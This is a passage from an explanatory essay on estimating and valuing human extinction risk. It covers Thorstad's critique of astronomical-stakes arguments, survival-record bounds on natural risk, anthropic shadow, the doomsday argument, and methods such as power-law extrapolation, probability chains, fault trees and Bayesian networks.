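People who survive this century could still go extinct in a later one. Bostrom's multiplication leaves out that later risk, because it treats preventing extinction now as securing the whole future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a model he credits to Toby Ord to show how much this matters.

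Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and count a century only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*, or only four centuries' worth of value.

Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings *v* for this century, plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, which together make *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth

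*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*. The gain is 0.1*v* in both cases. When the risk is higher, the project prevents more danger now, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter, and these two effects cancel exactly.

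Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. Since *v* covers the lives of billions of people, a project that removed a tenth of the risk would still be among the best things anyone could do. But the gain is no longer astronomical, and by Thorstad's reckoning, a project that cut this century's risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty.

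He tries several changes to the model. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5*v*. With that faster growth and a risk of 0.2%, removing a tenth of the risk gains nearly 50,000*v*, so in these cases a higher estimate of risk weakens the case for prevention. Without any growth in value, a project that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v* at 20% risk.

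The values become very large again if we assume that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
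|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The danger has to be brief as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

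Sagan and Ord argue that the risk could fall because humanity's wisdom, which has grown more slowly than its power, may yet catch up, for instance if people become more patient and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large drop in risk. India and China each hold more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would increase the number of people their governments care about less than sevenfold.

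Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, they should spend a larger share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his economic model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction think it comes from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather leave the cost to others.

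A third hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

Another defence, which Thorstad mentions but does not assess, is that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. Anyone who regards AI as the greatest hazard of this century has reason to take this defence seriously, because the same technology could then determine both whether people survive and how safe they are afterwards.

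Defenders of the large-stakes case also don't need to be sure that risk will fall. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to one in a billion per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 16 million *v*. Even if someone gives this scenario only one chance in a thousand, it contributes about 16,000*v* to the expected gain, compared with 0.1*v* if the danger never ends. This is a good reply to Thorstad, but it makes the value of prevention depend on an unlikely scenario in which the gain is enormous.

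### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny chance of a vast payoff decide what to do, and many people refuse to act that way. Suppose a stranger promises to save 10<sup>50</sup> lives in return for a passer-by's wallet. If only expected value counts, the passer-by should hand it over unless the promise is almost inconceivably unlikely to be true.

Nordhaus makes a similar objection to the dismal theorem. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a strike is 10<sup>−20</sup> or far lower. He would treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

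However, ignoring small probabilities also goes wrong. Suppose a government disregards any change in risk smaller than one in a million. It would reject 10,000 projects that each cut the chance of extinction by one in two million, although together they would cut it by one in 200. Defenders of prevention add that extinction itself may be quite likely, since some published estimates for this century exceed 10%. Someone who helps slightly to avert a likely disaster is more like a voter in a close election than like the passer-by with the wallet.

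This answers the objection for projects whose effects people can roughly estimate. It does not work for Bostrom's reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, because nobody could tell whether a project lowered the risk by that much or raised it. Even for much larger effects, the direction can be unclear. Thorstad notes that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, and that Ord considers this the greater danger.

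### Extreme measures

Very large stakes can also seem to excuse terrible acts. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, as in the earlier example, a war that killed a million people but lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would on average save 10 million lives, ten times as many as it killed. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks recommends keeping pre-emptive action against other countries available as a last resort, though against much larger risks than this.

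Parfit's comparison does not by itself imply that anyone may kill the innocent to make extinction slightly less likely. He ranks outcomes, and people can agree with his ranking while denying that such killing is permissible. This reply is sound but incomplete. Many people who believe in such moral limits also think the limits stop applying when enough lives are at stake, and extinction puts the most lives at stake.

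A more practical reply is that extreme measures are often dangerous in themselves. A war could escalate, and a government that gained emergency powers over the whole world might never give them up. The supposed one-in-a-billion benefit is also far too small to verify, while the million deaths would be nearly certain.

Concern for the distant future can also favour restraint. During the Cold War, Westerners argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) thought this choice too narrow, perhaps most importantly because it ignored a nuclear war's effect on future generations. He thought that counting those generations strengthened the case against relying on nuclear threats.

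### Counting only people who exist

Most of these calculations count it as a loss when happy people never exist. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) explains that the usual case for reducing existential risk assumes that creating a person who lives happily for 50 years is as good as giving an existing person 50 more happy years. Many people disagree. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Melinda Roberts 2025) considers a third child Roberts could have had but didn't. Even if the child would have been happy, it is hard to say who is worse off because the child was never born.

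If only the harm to people who die matters, Parfit ranked the two differences in the wrong order. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war.

Parfit's main reply starts from the fact that major policies affect when people meet and have children, and so, after a few generations, which people are born. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off. A morality that counts only harm to particular people cannot explain why the choice was wrong.

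This is a serious problem for the view, but it does not fully defend Parfit's comparison. The victims of the energy policy exist and suffer, unlike people who are never born. Parfit also admitted that he had not found a theory that explained such cases without leading to absurd conclusions in others. His appeal to science, art and justice avoids part of the difficulty, since a person can regret that these will end without believing that not being born harms anyone.

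There is also a case for prevention that counts only people now alive. Matheny argued that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, the usual ways of valuing a life would justify spending as much as $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. The United States was then spending $4 million a year on detecting asteroids. The $20 billion defence system imagined earlier gives a similar result. It would save an average of 4,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, at $5 million each. Weitzman suggests, very roughly, that people value preventing one death among them at a hundred times the average person's yearly consumption. In a country where that consumption is $50,000, the value is also $5 million.

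This argument does not depend on whether risk will fall in later centuries, and Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to pass such a test. It also cannot justify the war that kills a million people, since a one-in-a-billion cut in risk would save only eight of the people now alive, on average. But it gives extinction little importance beyond its death toll. By this reasoning, preventing a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity deserves as much effort as preventing extinction if the pandemic is ten times as likely, and much of the money for preventing disasters should go to ones that would leave billions of people alive.

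## What can the past tell us about the chance of extinction?

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and no natural hazard has wiped them out. Surviving that long would be unlikely if the natural risk were very high. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the total risk from natural causes could be.

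Our ancestors' long survival is evidence even about natural hazards that scientists have never heard of, because those hazards would have threatened them too. The more obvious method is to list the natural hazards, estimate the chance that each kills everyone and add up the results, but nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

### The survival record

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same number *m* every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years in a row is

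(1 − *m*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If a species' yearly risk of extinction is 1 in a million, it has an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, that chance falls to about 10%. If the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000, the chance is less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

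Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction this century above 2% must therefore attribute most of that risk to dangers our ancestors did not face.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. If our species is 315,000 years old, as a fossil from Morocco suggests, the 10% limit becomes 1 in 137,000 a year. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, is about 2 million years old, and its survival lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes.

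The limit based on the genus is less reliable than the others. Several human species died out during those 2 million years, so the record shows only that nothing killed every kind of human at once. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the limits based on our own species but slightly above the one based on the genus. But *Homo sapiens* is more numerous and widespread than most mammals and eats a more varied diet, which should make it harder to wipe out.

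The 10% in these calculations is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were at the limit. The chance that the true risk is above the limit is a different quantity, which also depends on other evidence. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high risk could reasonably conclude that our ancestors were lucky.

The risk doesn't have to be exactly constant, because the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. It matters more whether natural hazards are as dangerous now as they were for our ancestors. Modern medicine and food stores should make them less dangerous, but the risk analyst Seth Baum objects that modern society may be more fragile. Solar storms harmed nobody for most of history, but one like the storm that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 could now damage power grids and satellites. A disease that once killed a single isolated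 group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread around the world. Even a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could start a nuclear war if a government mistook it for an attack.

Baum is mainly concerned with the collapse of civilisation, and humanity's 200,000-year history is poor evidence about that because people mostly lived without civilisation. His objection is weaker against the limit on the chance of extinction, since a power failure would not kill people who live without electricity. Disease is the hardest case for that limit, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year only if modern conditions had made the danger at least 14 times greater than it was for our ancestors.

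### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

For some hazards, scientists can also estimate their frequency directly from craters, volcanic deposits and observations of stars. The table gives the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. Flood basalts are vast outpourings of lava that continue for many thousands of years.

| Natural event | Average interval | Could it kill everyone? |
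|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | Unlikely. Some researchers expect less than a global catastrophe. |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | Possibly, if dust blocks enough sunlight to stop plants growing. |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 years (an older estimate was 1.1 million) | Unlikely at the lower end of this range. |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | Possibly. Scientists link several to mass extinctions, but people might have time to adapt. |
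| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | Possibly, but people might survive under shelter. |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | Possibly, with the same doubt. |

If every impact by an asteroid at least 5 km across, every flood basalt eruption and every nearby stellar explosion killed everyone, together they would cause extinction about once in 4.7 million years, a rate well below the limit from the survival record. The risk from asteroids this century is lower than average because astronomers have found more than 90% of the large ones near the Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it.

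Our species' survival so far suggests that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. Large eruptions are the only events in the table that happen more often than that. They happen about once every 17,000 years. Our species has lived through about a dozen, so they can't usually kill everyone. Toba was the largest eruption of the past 2 million years. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

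### The anthropic shadow

The argument about eruptions may seem weak, because if one of those dozen eruptions had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" covers the histories that nobody could observe because they would have left no survivors.

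Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a numerical example. Suppose that over some long period there is a 50% chance of an enormous eruption, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Consider 1,000 planets like the Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which one in 11 has an eruption in its past. If the inhabitants treated those histories as typical, they would put the chance of an eruption at about 9% instead of 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5.

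The gap is wider for deadlier catastrophes. If an eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom similarly argue that the long survival of life on Earth is not enough to show that disasters capable of destroying whole regions of space are rare.

If this argument is right, it could also weaken the survival limits. Perhaps a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, in which case anyone able to study the question must belong to a species that has already survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long people take to become able to study their own history.

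In the simplest model, a species develops science in a single chance step. Even if that step normally takes far longer than 200,000 years, the limits change little. The stricter one goes from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the other from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and science typically takes a million, the few species that develop science before dying out will nearly all do so very early and have only a short past, so a long past is still evidence of low risk.

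The limits fail only if science almost never develops early. In the most extreme model, it always takes exactly 200,000 years, so we could infer nothing about the risk from having survived that long. The team finds this implausible because chance affects nearly every biological and cultural process. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is evidence against a fixed timetable, though it doesn't prove that science could have developed much sooner.

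Later critics argue that no correction is needed. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that if eruptions are common, survivors will tend to find fewer in their past than the true rate would suggest. But people estimating the risk have to reason from the record to the rate, and their survival is evidence that the rate is low. He argues that these two effects cancel.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50%, and 1,000 safer ones, where it is 10%. As before, people survive one eruption in ten. Afterwards, 50 dangerous planets and 10 safer ones have both people and an eruption in their past. Someone who finds traces of an eruption should think their planet is five times as likely to be dangerous as safer. A person who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would reach the same answer by comparing 50% with 10%. The ratio is the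 same because, in both groups, people die out on nine-tenths of the planets that have an eruption.

Over many periods, the evidence from survival becomes very strong. People would survive 20 periods about six times in a million on a planet with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and 18% of the time on a planet with a 1 in 11 chance. Survivors who find that eruptions happened in about one period in 11 should therefore believe that this is roughly the true rate.

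Toby Crisford makes a similar case in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. He can infer from his survival that he probably picked the safer gun, which gives him a reason to keep it for a second round. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000 games.

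This is a strong reply to the claim that survivors can learn nothing from having survived. Thomas applies the same criticism to the 2019 tests. They assume that people lived long enough to develop science, but reaching that stage is itself evidence of low risk. When he includes this evidence, he gets the original limits again. The disagreement over our species' record is therefore small, unless science needs a nearly fixed amount of time to develop.

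Thomas's argument depends on the premise that people should reason about the chance of an eruption as they would about a coin toss, even though whether the volcano erupts affects how many people will ever live. Defenders of the doomsday argument reject this kind of premise.

### The doomsday argument

In 1983, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed the doomsday argument that Leslie defended. It starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. Leslie estimated that about 60 billion people had been born so far.

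Suppose two futures seem equally likely at first, a short one in which 120 billion people will ever live and a long one in which 12 trillion will. If a person could equally well have been anyone who ever lives, the chance of having a particular birth rank near 60 billion is 1 in 120 billion in the short future and 1 in 12 trillion in the long one. That rank is 100 times as likely in the short future, so learning it should raise the probability of that future from 50% to about 99%.

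The result depends on the starting probability. Someone who at first gave the short future a 1% chance would raise it to slightly more than 50%. Leslie's claim is about the size of this shift, and he does not give a single figure for the risk.

A simpler version does produce a figure. If each person has a 95% chance of being among the last 95% of all humans, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1.2 trillion people will ever live. If 10 billion people are alive at a time and each lives 80 years, humanity would reach that total in about 9,100 years.

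The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used time instead of births in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place at the centre of the planets, and Gott assumed that we are not observing humanity at a special time either. If so, there is a 95% chance that the present falls in the middle 95% of human history.

At the early end of that range, 2.5% of history has passed. The past is one-fortieth of the total, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late end only one-fortieth remains, so the future is 1/39 as long as the past. With a past of 200,000 years, the limits are

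200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years

200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

Gott gives humanity a 95% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. In PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he says this range fits the average mammal species, which lasts about 2 million years. That is weak support for his estimate, because the upper limit is about 1,500 times the lower one.

Gott also tested his formula on the 313 world leaders in power on a particular day in 1993. *Space Longevity* reports that it gave correct ranges for 94.55% of them, almost exactly the expected 95%. But a method can be right about 95% of a large, mixed group and still give bad predictions for members we know something about. For example, Gott's formula gives a 50-year-old woman an even chance of living past 100 and a 2.5% chance of living past the age of 2,000.

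Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the assumption behind Gott's rule, that a thing is equally likely to be at any point in its life, makes sense only before anyone knows its age. Once people know the age, they should rule out lifespans shorter than that and judge how likely the rest are from what they know about things of that kind. Caves would use Gott's rule only where there is no identifiable time scale.

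He illustrates the difference with the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Under Gott's rule, they had a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every major-league team had the same chance each year, they had a 26% chance. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate was based on relevant information that Gott's rule leaves out.

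The birth-rank version faces a different problem, which philosophers call the reference class problem. To treat yourself as a random member of a group, you have to choose the group. It could be *Homo sapiens*, all species of *Homo*, or every intelligent being in the universe, and it may or may not include descendants who differ greatly from us. The answer also depends on whether you count births or years. At the same 95% level, Gott's method, which counts years, would give humanity at most another 3.8 million years, about 400 times as long as the birth-rank version.

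*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) plays down this difficulty, arguing that the choice of group does not affect the important conclusions, provided the group is large enough for the question. Its main example also shows that such reasoning may be of little use. Alice, who was born in Wales, knows nothing about the populations of countries, so she starts by giving Wales a 50% chance of having more people than the United States. Because a randomly chosen person is more likely to come from the larger country, her Welsh birth raises this to 75%. Her conclusion is reasonable given how little she knows, but Wales has far fewer people than the United States, as a census would show her.

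Another objection uses the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. In the earlier example, the long future contains 100 times as many people, so any particular person has 100 times as many chances to be born in it. This multiplies its probability relative to the short future by 100, which cancels the effect of birth rank and makes the two futures equally likely again.

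The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument, but many people find one of its implications just as hard to accept. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many inhabitants of the universe as the other. Under the assumption, a philosopher could declare the theory with more inhabitants almost certainly true without looking at any further evidence.

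*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) takes into account how observers might be spread through the universe and argues that the self-indication assumption cannot defeat the doomsday argument. It puts the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 18% per century. Bostrom, in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle*, considers the doomsday argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

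Even a supporter of the argument should treat its result as a starting guess, to be revised using what we know about the hazards that might end our species. Neither birth rank nor the age of the species carries any information about asteroids, weapons or laboratories. Gott argued that his estimate "may be the best we can find" because we have no records of how long other intelligent species last, but we do have some information about the hazards to our own.

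### Threats without a long record

The survival limits do not apply to man-made threats, because our ancestors never faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. Even if they carried a 1 in 36 chance of human extinction every year, people would have had a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years since then. By the same standard that gives 1 in 87,000 for natural hazards, our survival rules out only a yearly nuclear risk above 1 in 36. A yearly risk of 1 in 36 would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. We have an even shorter record with engineered pathogens, and none with superhuman AI.

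Humanity's survival since 1945 is still some evidence that the risk of extinction in that period was low. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* examines the opposing claim, which the anthropic shadow would imply, that surviving the Cold War tells us nothing about how dangerous it was. Suppose the Cold War had either a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Humanity would survive in nine out of ten worlds with the lower risk and one out of ten with the higher risk, so survival favours the lower risk by nine to one. But this is little evidence about the danger of a later arms race with different weapons.

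Gott's rule seems to avoid the problem, since it covers every cause of extinction at once. If humanity is 200,000 years old, the rule gives a chance of only about 1 in 2,000 that it will end in the next century. But someone worried about nuclear weapons could count from 1945 instead, and the rule would then give a 55% chance that the nuclear age will end within a century, whether through disarmament or disaster. The rule offers no way to decide which starting date is relevant to extinction.

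Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take the lower end of Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one in three, and suppose that one in 1,000 such wars would kill everyone. The risk of extinction that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural hazards. But if only one in a million such wars would kill everyone, the risk would have been 1 in 3 million, lower than any of their limits. No nuclear war on that scale has ever happened, so there is no record to show which number is closer to the truth.

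## How do analysts estimate threats that have no precedent?

The estimate for the Cuban Missile Crisis was the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would kill everyone. History offers some evidence about the first probability but none about the second, which analysts have to guess. They have developed several methods to make such guesses less arbitrary.

Two reviews compare these methods. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) complained that no published estimate of a high risk of human extinction rested on a suitable, rigorous method, and they assessed seven methods that analysts could use. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and examined how researchers had arrived at them.

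### Extrapolating from smaller events

No biological attack has killed billions of people, but historians have recorded attacks and wars that killed far fewer. If the frequency of these events varies regularly with their size, an analyst can extend the pattern to estimate the frequency of events larger than any on record.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, do this for biological weapons. Earlier researchers had found that deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For attacks with chemical or biological weapons, that factor is about 3, or 10<sup>0.5</sup>. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would then be

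(5,000,000,000)<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.000014

or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, and suppose that one in ten attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction. This gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million.

The method works only if the same power law holds for attacks that kill a few people and attacks that kill billions. In one review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 caused any deaths, killing five people. Small attacks are poor evidence about which exponent holds for huge ones, and changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would make attacks that kill 5 billion people about nine times rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also admit that a method based on past attacks leaves out what they consider the main source of future risk, new technology that would make such weapons easier to build.

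Experts can interpret the record differently even when a hazard is well documented. Beard and colleagues quote a geophysicist who compared two estimates for severe solar storms and could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

When an event has rarely or never happened, analysts can better estimate its likelihood by counting near misses. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once every 250 years on average. There is a 67% chance that a century passes without a hit, and someone who counted only hits would then have no events on which to base an estimate. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate. Researchers have used false alarms and crises in the same way to study nuclear war.

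### Multiplying a chain of steps

When nothing similar has happened on a smaller scale, analysts can divide a disaster into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities, as in the formula for the three layers of defence. They have to estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

The numbers in this example are invented. The first column of figures is an analyst's original estimate. In the next column every step is 50% more likely, and in the last every step is a third less likely.

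| Step | Original | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a very deadly virus this century | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| It escapes, if someone builds it | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| It spreads worldwide, if it escapes | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| It kills everyone, if it spreads worldwide | 1% | 1.5% | 0.67% |
| **All four steps happen** | **0.06%** | **0.30%** | **0.012%** |

Few people could defend choosing 40% over 60% or 27% as the chance that an imaginary virus escapes. But raising or lowering all four probabilities in the chain by the same factor of 1.5 changes their product by a factor of about five, so the highest result is about 25 times the lowest. A longer chain would widen this range. The chain also covers only one route to extinction, so the total risk must be higher than its product if there are any others.

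Millett and Snyder-Beattie checked their power-law extrapolation with a chain of probabilities. Using an official risk assessment, they estimated the yearly chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". Over a century, the chain gives a risk of 0.00016% to 0.008%, compared with 0.014% from the power law. They also report a survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, more than 10,000 times the lowest figure from the chain.

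### A dispute about laboratory viruses

People who use the same chain of probabilities for the same hazard can also reach very different answers. In the early 2010s, virologists altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn how a natural virus might start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby argued in 2014 that this work was too dangerous. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads.

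For the first step they used American records, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at the relevant level of security, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the second they used a probability of 5 to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a probability between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800 per laboratory per year.

Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments in Rotterdam, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and therefore started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 years of work by one person. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's extra precautions, then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by another 80% for antiviral drugs. For onward spread, he divided the original 5 to 60% by 100 because treated workers would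 shed less virus, by 100 again for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He estimated that, with ten people working there, an infection that spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million. Beard and colleagues use the case to show that a clear method is not necessarily objective.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called both the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Based on clinical data, they thought treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious. They also described three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it was safe. In such a case, the people exposed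 would be in another building, unvaccinated and unaware that they needed treatment or quarantine.

This last objection weakens Fouchier's estimate the most. He multiplies his reductions together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but an unnoticed infection would be neither treated nor quarantined. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Treatment and quarantine then can't cut the chance of onward spread below a tenth of the original 5%, or 0.5%. Modest further reductions for vaccination and for the virus's adaptation to ferrets would bring it to about 0.15%, some 600 times Fouchier's lowest figure.

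Fouchier could reasonably argue that the records for ordinary laboratories overstated the danger of his own. He could also cite a decade of such experiments without a recorded infection, but that is a very short record for a claim about billions of years.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers developed fault trees to study how complicated systems break down. They put the failure at the top and work backwards through the ways it could happen. An "and" gate joins events that must all occur to cause the failure, and an "or" gate joins events that can each cause it alone. At an "and" gate, the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. At an "or" gate with two independent causes that have probabilities of 10% and 5%, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%.

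A fault tree, unlike a single chain, can include many routes to the same disaster, and it shows where an extra safeguard would help most. Researchers have built one for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. But ordinary fault trees are poor at representing a single cause behind several failures, such as the unnoticed infection in Fouchier's laboratory.

A Bayesian network accounts for shared causes by including them in the diagram. Each point in the diagram represents an uncertain quantity, and a table gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it.

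Imagine that half of all laboratories are careful, half are careless, and each has two safeguards. Each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time in a careful laboratory and 90% of the time in a careless one. Both therefore fail 1% of the time in careful laboratories and 81% of the time in careless ones, which averages 41%. An analyst who multiplied the average failure rates of the two safeguards, 50% each, would get only 25%. A Bayesian network would give the correct figure because it includes the type of laboratory. If one safeguard failed, the network would also raise the probability that the laboratory was careless, and so the probability that the other safeguard would fail.

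To use a Bayesian network, a modeller has to fill in all of its probability tables. When evidence is scarce, the answer may depend heavily on the modeller's starting beliefs. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk, though researchers had used them for smaller catastrophes such as floods.

### How the reviews rate the methods

Tonn and Stiefel judged methods by nine criteria, including the effort required, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. One of the methods, evidential reasoning, lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Considering human adaptability, for example, someone might assign 30% of their belief to humanity surviving the next 1,000 years and 10% to it dying out, and leave the other 60% undecided. They then do the same for other evidence and combine the results with a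 formula. In another method, people imagine particular ways humanity could die out before they give a number.

The table shows how Beard and colleagues rated the methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the available evidence), uncertainty (how well it deals with what nobody knows), accessibility (how easily a small research group can use it) and utility (how much its results help people who make decisions).

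| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
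| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past accuracy or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

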